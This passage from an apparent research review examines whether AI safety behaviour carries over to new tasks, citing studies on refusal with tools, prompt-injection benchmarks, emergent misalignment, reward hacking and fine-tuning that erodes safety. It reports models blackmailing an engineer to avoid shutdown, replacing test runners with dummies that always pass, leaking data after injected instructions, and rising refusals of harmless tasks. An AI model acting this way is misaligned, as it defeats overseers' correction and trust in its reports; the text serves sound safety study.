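However, the ratio is largest at a = 0.05 because the unsafe task is almost trivial there. The system returns to its target with hardly any control, so the unsafe teacher does nearly nothing whatever the task. The safe rule is smoother at 0.05 than at 0.35. A high ratio therefore means only that safe behaviour is much harder to learn than a very easy alternative, not that it is especially hard to learn.

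### Errors on tasks the learner had not seen

The Lipschitz constant measures the worst case over all pairs of tasks, so a learner could still do well on most of them. The researchers therefore also trained learners to imitate each kind of teacher in three settings.

The first setting was the control problem itself, with ten dimensions. In the second, a small neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to 30 target positions in training and 10 new ones in testing. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes in the air, and another had trained against an opponent that pushed the quadcopter with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. The third setting was a customer-records system, with rules like those in the salesperson's example. GPT-5.2 was the teacher, with or without the safety rules in its instructions. The learner was a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, which trained on 24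 kinds of task and was tested on six others.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, copes with pushes | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

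For the first two settings, the error is the squared difference between the learner's action and the teacher's, in ten-thousandths of the squared size of the teacher's action. For customer records, it is the share of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's. In every setting, the learners copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on seen tasks, but copied the safe teachers much less well on unseen tasks.

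More data did not remove the gap in linear control. In a second version of that experiment, the learner saw the correct K for 64,000 tasks. Its error on new tasks was still 1,266 with the safe teacher and 14 with the unsafe one. On the training tasks, it fitted the safe rule more closely than the unsafe one, so poor learning in training can't explain the gap.

These numbers measure disagreement with two different teachers, not how dangerous the learner is. A learner that reproduced most of the safe teacher's warnings would have a higher error than a perfect copy of the unsafe teacher, but it would break fewer rules. Even the largest quadcopter error is less than 2% of the action's squared size, and we can't tell from it whether the quadcopter hit a cube.

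The matching rule for customer records may also exaggerate the gap, because warnings are free text and the rule counts a correct warning in different words as an error. The safe teacher's demonstrations contained 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher's 2,349. If the extra actions were mostly warnings, they made up about 12% of the safe teacher's actions. That is more than the nine points by which the learner's error rose on unseen tasks, so differences in wording may explain some of the rise.

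The learners also had to infer safety from examples alone. The quadcopter had no information about where the cubes were, so its route to a new target could pass a cube that no demonstration had come near. The language model never received the rules for customer records. Developers usually give a real agent its rules in writing, and a larger model has already learned a good deal about personal data and fake email addresses. This language model, with one billion weights and 24 kinds of task, had little such knowledge.

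All the learners were also trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning lets an agent find out what happens when it ignores a danger, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments it caused much less forgetting than imitation did. That result does not show whether it also helps safe conduct transfer. The experiments with these learners are good evidence that safe behaviour can be harder than skill to infer from a few demonstrations, but weak evidence about large models that have written rules and broader training.

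### The same model with and without tools

Several studies from 2026 test larger models by giving the same model similar requests as a chatbot and as an agent with tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative. It uses requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and moves from chat to tool use in three steps. It first adds a prompt that encourages tool use, then makes the tools visible while asking for an ordinary reply, and finally tells the model to use them. The table gives refusal rates on harmful requests for five of the eight models.

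| Model | Chat | Agent-style prompt | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Refusals fell in all eight models when the tools became visible, while the prompt made little consistent difference. Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from the models' internal activity which requests were harmful, but the models refused requests that involved tools only when the signal of harm was stronger than for other requests.

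Recognition of harmful requests may also weaken somewhat. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) uses a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. On agent requests, a pattern derived from chat ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 74% of the time, compared with 83% for a pattern derived from agent requests.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether restoring the refusal signal would make agents safe. They gave five models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Resetting the refusal signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all. Strengthening the signal enough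 to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also stopped harmless tool use or degraded the output, so a stronger tendency to refuse is evidently not the same as an ability to act safely.

A low rate of unsafe calls can hide the same weakness. The model with the lowest rate, Command R, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a similar pattern in six models that were frontier models in February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of attempts to misuse it, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share with no forbidden call was only 11% to 24% across all six models. The scoring accounts for part of this low share, because in most domains any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden.

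Cartagena and Teixeira also found models refusing in words after making the forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, this happened in 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals. Some of these cases may be less serious than they sound, since a model could look up patient records, realise what they contained and decline to pass them on. But a model that deletes the records or sends a payment can't undo the harm by refusing afterwards.

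The size of the gap varies a lot between studies. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), models that read both images and text failed to refuse only 5.7 percentage points more often on average with tools. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

### Legitimate work with a rule or a trap

Those studies all concern harmful requests, so they test refusal. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) comes closer to testing safe execution. It uses bank transfers with a limit of $1,000 each and a policy that also bans splitting a larger sum into several payments. In one example, a user asked the model to send $2,000 and described the transfer as an internal correction. The model declined in chat, but when it had a transfer tool, it sent $1,000 twice.

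With tools, Llama 3.1 broke the policy on 85% of ambiguous requests, 63% of plain requests and 12% of requests that claimed an emergency. The figures for Mistral, a smaller model, were 76%, 0% and 18%. According to the abstract, both models always followed the policy in chat, but in the results, Mistral gave advice that broke it on up to 18% of requests in some categories.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that a chatbot without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so Yu and colleagues are comparing bad advice with bad actions. A fairer control would ask the chatbot to write out the exact transfers it would make. Their claim about safeguards is also doubtful. On requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer 82% of the time when software blocked such transfers, and completed one 41% of the time when nothing blocked them. Yu and colleagues attribute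 the difference to blocking, which can't be right, because the lower figure comes from the condition without blocking.

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested safe execution most directly. Its agents did ordinary office work in conversations of up to 64 turns and encountered hostile content in a file of working instructions, an email or a web page. Attacks succeeded in 40% of the 120 cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% against GPT-5.1, with three other models in between. Sonnet never forwarded passwords or carried out a destructive action, but it leaked data in 65% of the cases where that was the attack's goal.

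Small details of the task affected the agent's behavior. One comparison used three web pages that looked the same and reached the agent in the same way, but differed in how the hostile content was phrased. Sonnet checked a command against other sources, yet it accepted a false statement of fact and copied it into its work. An agent that has learned to distrust commands on web pages may not have learned to question factual claims there.

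Wei and colleagues conclude that safety also depends on the scaffold around the model, because Sonnet's rate rose from 40.0% to 48.6% on a different scaffold. This evidence is weak because the percentages for that scaffold are consistent with 72 cases, not 120, and with so few cases a difference of 8.6 points could easily be chance. The results also include no chat baseline, so they show that agents often fail at safe execution, but not that models are less safe as agents than in chat.

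### Failed transfer or missing training data

One explanation for the gap between chat and tool use, given by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *AgentAlign*, is that the models had too little safety training with tools. The researchers fine-tuned three families of open models on examples of agents refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones, and safety on AgentHarm improved by 35.8% to 79.5%.

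This explanation is compatible with failed transfer, because the models would not have needed separate refusal training with tools if refusal learned in chat had carried over fully. The comparisons therefore show that transfer from chat to tool use was incomplete, but not that safety transfers less well than skill, since the models had probably practised using tools far more than using them safely.

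Sometimes an agent can already act safely and only needs a prompt to do so. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a tool for refusing and instructions that allowed a safety check before each action. Without additional training, both models went from refusing none of the harmful AgentHarm tasks to refusing over 90%. The initial figure of zero may be misleading, since GPT-5 did little harm even when it was recorded as refusing nothing. Both models also began to refuse about a fifth of harmless tasks. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, adding a safety reminder to GPT-5.2's instructions raised the share of runs without forbidden calls from 31% to 73%.

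Agarwal and colleagues also trained four open models by reinforcement learning on agent tasks, then tested them on benchmarks with tools and dangers that differed from those in training. The harm score of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on AgentHarm fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and it never rose above 0.15 in six repeat runs. But Phi-4 became easier to attack. Hostile instructions in the user's prompt succeeded 28% of the time after training, up from 19%, although the model also refused far fewer harmless tasks. Safety training on agent tasks can therefore carry over to new ones, but how well depends on the model.

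To find out whether safety transfers less well than skill, researchers would have to train one model equally in both on the same tasks, then test both on new tasks. The quadcopter and customer-records experiments come closest. A stronger experiment would use a large model with the rules in its instructions, and would count how often the model breaks those rules instead of how often its actions differ from a teacher's.

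## When safety training on some tasks carries over to others

Some experiments have found that training a model on one task changes its conduct on others that have almost nothing in common with it, even though safety learned in chat often fails when the same model is given tools. Models that learned to write insecure code began giving malicious advice about marriage, and models rewarded for good conduct in conversations about health became less likely to cheat at programming.

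The usual explanation is that training can change a model's general traits. A language model's original training text is by and about people of every kind, including fictional villains, so the model can write like any of them. Later training makes it write as a single character, or persona, that of a helpful assistant. If a training example contains an answer that only a careless or malicious character would give, training may fit it most easily by making the model more like that character on all tasks. A careful and honest answer could have the opposite effect.

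If this hypothesis is right, how far trained behaviour carries over to other tasks depends on what it implies about the model's character. If training instead taught a separate precaution for each task, the behaviour would carry over only to tasks that need the same precaution.

### Bad conduct that spreads from narrow training

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Researchers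 call this spread emergent misalignment.

The control experiments are the best evidence that character matters. When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, training on the same code did not produce similar misalignment. In that setting, writing the flawed code was helpful. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its answers.

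The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those models did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code model did, but it still usually refused harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusal would have missed the misalignment.

The spread was uneven, however. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained to continue lists of numbers, using examples written by a model instructed to be evil. It gave more misaligned answers when the test questions were formatted more like the training data. The insecure-code models also gave more misaligned answers when asked to respond in code, including some models that had seemed unaffected. So whether a trait appears can depend partly on the format of the request, and a test in ordinary chat may not reveal it.

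Training examples need not look harmful to make a model misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write number sequences. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. This is hard to explain as a precaution, or the lack of one, carrying over from one task to another.

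### A persona inside the network

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set made the model broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning.

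Of 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested whether each could cause misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activity made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, this is stronger evidence for the persona hypothesis than a correlation would be. They found nine other features with similar effects, several of them linked to sarcasm, so "persona" here refers to a group of features.

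The same team at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning produced emergent misalignment when a grader rewarded a reasoning model for bad advice. A reward is just a number and carries far less information than a written answer to copy, so they take the result as a sign that the training drew on a character the model could already represent.

They also reversed the change. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice cut it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training therefore seems to affect both a general tendency toward misalignment and the specific habit of writing insecure code, and the health advice suppressed the tendency while leaving more of the habit in place.

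These experiments use artificial data in which a large share of the answers are bad. In tests by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad, although the toxic persona feature became more active at 5%. Gulati and Raval, in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found substantial harm with 10% harmful data in a model with four billion weights. They also measured a misalignment score of about 71 when the test included images, compared with about 41 when it used text alone.

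### Cheating that did not become a trait

Reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a high score, seems a likely source of the same problem because developers can reward it by accident. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on programming tasks with many kinds of flaws. The models learned inventive ways to cheat, such as replacing the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success.

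The cheating spread to some new tasks, including a chess game against a strong computer opponent, but it was less common outside programming. Broader misconduct barely appeared. Misaligned answers to the questions used by Betley and colleagues stayed at around 1%, and tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious users showed no meaningful change. When the researchers added training instructions that called cheating "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable", the models kept cheating but still did not become misaligned in other ways.

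Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and only a slight general inclination to use them. One of their hypotheses is that the variety of the training environments caused this. A model that can always use the same trick may learn a general tendency to cheat, while a model that needs many different tricks may learn each as a separate skill. If so, bad conduct would spread less from broad training than from narrow training, which would be good news for generalist agents. But they doubt this explanation, because Anthropic found strong emergent misalignment after reward hacking in training environments that were probably at least as varied.

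The choice of models does not explain the result either, since both became misaligned when trained to imitate insecure code. Reinforcement learning cannot be the whole reason, because it spread misalignment when it rewarded bad advice. Wang and colleagues report an intermediate case, in which reward hacking on real programming tasks did not cause broad misalignment but did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. The difference may arise because bad advice hurts the person asking, while a faked test result mostly just gets past an automated check, so cheating may imply less about the model's character.

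Yudelson and Ivanov warn that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned. But a commenter on their post reported that several earlier, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking had failed, so published results may exaggerate how easily misconduct spreads.

### Rewarding good conduct

If bad traits can spread from narrow training, good ones might too. In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They listed 15 traits, such as truthfulness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown). A language model then generated conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 domains, from medicine to creative writing, along with criteria for grading the answers.

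In one example, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes. This would require installing new software while most of the robots are working. A good answer is to look for a way to avoid the update or, if there isn't one, to update only a few robots that are charging and prepare a way to undo it.

These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. The comparison model trained with the same amount of computing on standard data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the training conversations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

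Some of those evaluations concerned health, which the training conversations also covered. The researchers therefore trained another model in which the 5% came only from health conversations, and tested it on 19 evaluations outside health. It improved on 17 of them, significantly on 14, and got significantly worse on one. On impossible programming tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The researchers also trained a third model on conversations that excluded health and science, and it improved on health evaluations.

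The most informative control used the same conversations with a different reward. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations when the grader rewarded good conduct, but on none when it rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. So practice with difficult situations was not enough, and the gain came from what the grader rewarded.

After the training, the model's score on a set of realistic software problems rose from 23.4% to 30.5%, and its scores on the other three tests of skill and instruction following did not fall.

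### How much of the gain is refusal

The new model also refused more often, with its refusal rate rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on questions that neither refused. The new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

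That average needs some care, because seven of the 20 evaluations measure the very traits that the model trained on. Their average gain was 0.199. On the other 13 it was 0.061, and it varied widely:

| Evaluation | Refusals, standard model | Refusals, new model | Gain where neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible programming tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
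| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

In the last three rows, the new model behaved about the same as the standard one when neither model refused. Refusing can be the right response in such tests, so leaving out those cases may hide real improvement. But the results on scheming and deception give little reason to think the new model became better at doing the work honestly.

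The result for tool use matters most for agents. The training conversations did not specifically reward good conduct with tools, yet misconduct in the test of deceptive tool use fell from 91.3% to 67.8%. The training did transfer from chat to tools, but the model still misbehaved in about two-thirds of cases. The paper's second measure of cheating on impossible programming tasks hardly changed, at 49.7% for the standard model and 47.3% for the new one.

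Gains were smaller on realistic inputs. The average improvement was 3.6 points on 16 evaluations built from real user conversations, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. This could be because the model behaves better when it recognises a test, though real conversations may also leave less room for improvement. The reported error bars cover variation between test questions but not between repeated training runs, so it is unknown how much another run would differ.

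The new model was also harder than the standard model to push towards bad conduct but about as easy to push towards good conduct, which fits the persona hypothesis well. Instructions to act as a harmful medical adviser cut the standard model's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but cut the new model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to act as a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09.

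### Why demonstrations were not enough at Anthropic

Anthropic started instead from a failure it had already found. In 2025 its researchers placed models in fictional dilemmas where a model acting as a company's agent could pursue its goal by doing something plainly wrong. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

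One hypothesis is that a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text when safety training does not cover a situation. It would then treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and do what an AI in such a story would do. Misconduct was considerably more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had evidently taught the model a character, but the model did not always act as that character.

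The researchers generated about 10,000 training examples, some 30 million tokens, in which the assistant faced dilemmas nearly identical to those in the tests and always declined the bad option. Training on them reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

The researchers then gave the model extra instructions while it generated the answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still declined the bad option, but its answers explained more fully why the option was wrong. Training on the best of these sets reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

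A much smaller set of three million tokens worked as well. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, but the assistant had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. Training on this advice also produced better results than either set of near-copies on a broader automated check of the model's conduct.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
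| Near-copies of the test, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good actions with better reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, good actions with better reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without the final rewriting | 3 million | 19% |

The last row shows that the result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the advice barely helped. This agrees with the OpenAI control, in which difficult conversations had little effect unless the grader rewarded the right conduct.

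It is less certain that the reasons caused the difference between 15% and 3%, because the extra instructions and the rewriting could also have changed the tone of the answers or the values they expressed. But the assistant declined the bad option in every set of near-copies, so that action alone cannot explain the difference.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. In one experiment, a large set of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. We would expect this if the persona hypothesis were right, because the stories show what kind of character an AI is without teaching the model how to handle the test.

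In another experiment, the researchers made chat training slightly more like work as an agent. They added tool descriptions to conversations in which users made harmful requests, though the tools were never useful, and made the background instructions more varied. The model's behavior in the dilemmas then improved slightly faster during reinforcement learning. Because they made both changes together, the tool descriptions may account for only part of this gain.

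Production models show the same contrast between narrow and broad training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on near-copies of the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on the near-copies. Training on near-copies of a test can therefore stop the test from revealing a problem without fixing the problem.

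### Learning to follow rules on new tasks

The dilemmas and deception tests mostly measure whether a model will do something it should recognise as wrong. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studied ordinary work under stated rules, which is closer to safe execution. The agent can do each task properly but earns more reward by breaking a rule, for example by using more of a paid service than it is allowed to.

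Shen trained copies of a model with four billion weights by reinforcement learning. Some copies received only the reward for the task. Others lost 1 point if they broke any rule along the way:

reward = value of the work − 1 if the agent broke a rule

In one task, the best possible score without breaking a rule was 0.87, and a strategy that broke rules scored 0.91. With the penalty, the rule-breaking strategy scores −0.09, so following the rules scores higher. The agent had the rules in its instructions but saw no examples of how to comply.

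Shen trained two copies of the model only on repairing software and certifying that it works, then tested them on dividing a budget over several periods. The copy trained with the penalty broke a rule profitably in 27.4% of 62 attempts, compared with 45.2% for the copy trained on task reward alone. Before this training, the model's rate was 32.3%, so most of the gap arose because training on task reward alone made that copy worse. The safety-trained copy improved on the starting model by only three attempts, which could easily be chance, so the result is weak evidence that safety transferred from one kind of task to another.

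The table gives the share of attempts in which each model broke no rule at all, whether or not breaking one would have paid.

| New task | Trained on | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a budget | Software repair | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| Releasing work while the requirements change | Budgets and paid services | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| The same, with changing permissions for outside services | Budgets and paid services | 42% | 45% | 56% |

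Safety training only prevented a decline on the first task, but on the second it made the agent clearly better than the starting model. The second task required the agent to notice that an earlier test report or approval no longer applied and to get a new one before releasing the work. The agent's training involved no reports or approvals, so it seems to have learned something general about checking which rules currently apply. On the third task, the benefit was smaller, and the agent still broke a rule in 44% of attempts.

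When Shen gave the safety-trained agents wider permission to use a paid service, they used it in 94% of attempts and completed nearly all the available work, so the training had not simply made them less willing to act. But each result comes from one training run per method and a single small model.

The same experiments show how easily training on useful work can teach bad conduct. When only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded breaking a rule, the model eventually broke it profitably in 47 of 48 attempts on new tasks involving the paid service. A generalist's training mix could contain such tasks without its developer noticing, because the amount of real work the model does also goes up.

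A safety mechanism can also transfer while the model stays unchanged. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on to recognise attacks spread over several requests. The training examples came from one group of tools, and attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time with eight other groups.

### The case that alignment generalises further

Soares argued that capabilities generalise further than alignment. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued the reverse, mainly on the grounds that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. People can tell that a bridge has collapsed without being able to build one, and they have moral opinions about technologies that nobody has invented. If an AI's values work similarly, it should be able to judge new situations well before it can act skilfully in them.

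Millidge also points out that human values appear throughout the text that language models train on. A model that predicts this text well has to learn what people approve of, so later training only has to direct it towards that knowledge. New capabilities, by contrast, often require practice and feedback from the world. The small amounts of data in the OpenAI and Anthropic experiments fit this argument, since three million tokens of advice could hardly teach a model ethics from nothing but could get it to use what it had already learned.

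However, in Rodríguez and colleagues' tests, models with tools carried out many requests that their internal activity still marked as harmful. Their knowledge of what is wrong had carried over to the new setting, but not their habit of acting on it. Millidge makes a strong case that the knowledge carries over, but a weaker one that the habit does.

Safety training also carries over less well where safety depends on local facts. General human values do not include, for example, the rule that an agent must warn a salesperson before changing a deal worth more than $5,000.

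### Traits, precautions and the evidence on safe execution

The evidence that safe execution transfers poorly and the evidence that good conduct spreads are easier to reconcile if safe execution has two parts:

chance of avoiding a danger = chance of recognising it × chance of acting on it once recognised

Suppose an office agent recognises 60% of the dangers in a new task and acts on 70% of those, so it avoids 42% of the dangers overall. Training that makes it more conscientious might lead it to act on 95% of the dangers it recognises, and it would then avoid 57% overall. However conscientious it becomes, it cannot avoid more than 60% except by luck. If written rules then raise recognition to 90%, it avoids about 86%.

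Most of the OpenAI and Anthropic tests involve dangers that are easy to recognise, such as blackmail and lying, so a change in traits can make a large difference. But the learners that imitated a safe quadcopter pilot or a careful records clerk needed to know where the forbidden cubes were or what the company's rules required, and they could not have learned this by becoming more honest. Shen's agents had the rules and learned to apply them to new kinds of work, though unevenly.

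The two parts overlap somewhat. One of the traits in the OpenAI study was planning for what could go wrong, which includes looking for dangers the user has not mentioned. The score for this trait rose from 0.372 to 0.576 on new conversations, so a habit of looking for dangers may transfer even when knowledge of particular dangers does not. The new conversations came from the same process as the training data, which makes them weaker evidence than the independent evaluations.

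What the training examples contain may matter more than the training method. OpenAI and Shen used reinforcement learning, while the quadcopter and customer-records learners imitated a teacher. Imitation alone doesn't explain the difference in results, because Anthropic's advice experiments also used it, and training models to imitate insecure code spread misconduct very effectively. An answer that explains why an action is wrong gives a model much more to apply to other tasks than the path of a quadcopter around an obstacle it cannot see.

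Model size is another likely factor. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker recent models, about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. If more capable models have a more unified character, good conduct should spread further in them too, and a model with one billion weights would be a poor guide to how safety transfers in a large agent. But these models differ in much more than size, and Gulati and Raval found strong effects in a model with only four billion weights. None of the experiments on good conduct trained models of several sizes in the same way.

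A more unified character would also make mistakes in training more harmful. If a developer accidentally rewards dishonest expense reports, a model that learns a general trait rather than separate habits may also become less honest in customer emails and safety checks. A developer who tested only expense reports would miss this.

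## Whether further training wears safety away

Safe behavior that carries over to new tasks may still be lost in later training. Developers keep training their models after safety training, and customers often fine-tune them for their own work. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety as the first task in a sequence and its decline as forgetting. On this view, a model can lose the habit of refusing harmful requests just as it can lose any other skill, and general methods for preventing forgetting should help protect it.

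### Harmless data and refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless data could reduce the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, two widely used chat models of the time. The damage varied across categories of harm and was generally greater when training took larger steps.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, on 100 everyday requests and answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 6% to 75%. For Qwen2.5, with seven billion weights, the share rose from 7% to 64%. When the researchers first trained Llama on 10,000 extra safety examples, it complied with none of the harmful requests, but the fine-tuning on everyday requests then raised the share to 60%.

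Other studies found much smaller losses of safety. In *SafeGene* (2026), fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks from 32.2% to 39.9%, averaged over five model families and four tasks. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on several harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes over the data, then less common. By the end, the two models with eight billion weights each were about as safe as at the start.

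Some of the reported damage may also come from faulty measurement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered safety questions with a single letter. An automatic judge labelled many of these replies unsafe. A one-letter reply to a request for dangerous instructions is harmless, though it shows that the model has lost a skill.

The size of the training steps explains part of the variation. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) taught the same Llama model general knowledge in two ways. With large steps, its average score on five other tests, two of them about safety, fell by 33.0 points. With smaller steps and smaller batches of examples, the average rose by 0.6 points, and the model also learned more of the new material. Guo and colleagues used the same step size as the large-step run. Their Llama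 model's general-knowledge score also fell, from 68.6 to 55.0, so the collapse in refusals was part of wider damage, though refusals fell most.

Careful training settings reduce the loss of safety but don't always prevent it. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on three subjects, each time choosing the settings that best balanced new learning against forgetting. Its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 77.2 to 75.1 after training on science, 73.8 after tool use and 65.2 after law-exam questions. The law-exam run also used the largest training steps, because the model learned little law with smaller ones. A subject that is hard to learn may therefore reduce safety simply because it requires larger steps.

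### Different losses on different tasks

In *Multitask-Bench*, first released in 2024 as *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, Aldahoul and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of four kinds of harmless training. They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples of summarising, coding, translating or classifying text, then tested each model on about 50 harmful requests of each of four types. The table gives the share of these requests that Llama 3.1 answered.

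| Harmless training | Harmful writing | Harmful code | Harmful translation | Harmful classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39% | 29% | 80% |
| Summarising | 0% | 33% | 43% | 69% |
| Coding | 4% | 90% | 100% | 91% |
| Translating | 0% | 26% | 98% | 91% |
| Classifying | 0% | 37% | 69% | 87% |

Training on code reduced safety the most. Llama became much more willing to translate harmful text after every kind of training, but it still refused nearly all requests to write such text. A developer who tested only writing requests would have seen almost no loss of safety. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash changed less, and training on translation made both more likely to refuse harmful coding requests.

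Some of these rates are weak evidence of forgetting. GPT-4o mini answered 92% of the harmful translation requests before any fine-tuning, so it had almost no safe behaviour to lose on that task. The judge also counted any answer as a failure, although a content moderator may have a good reason to ask for a translation of a hateful comment.

### Training for agent skills

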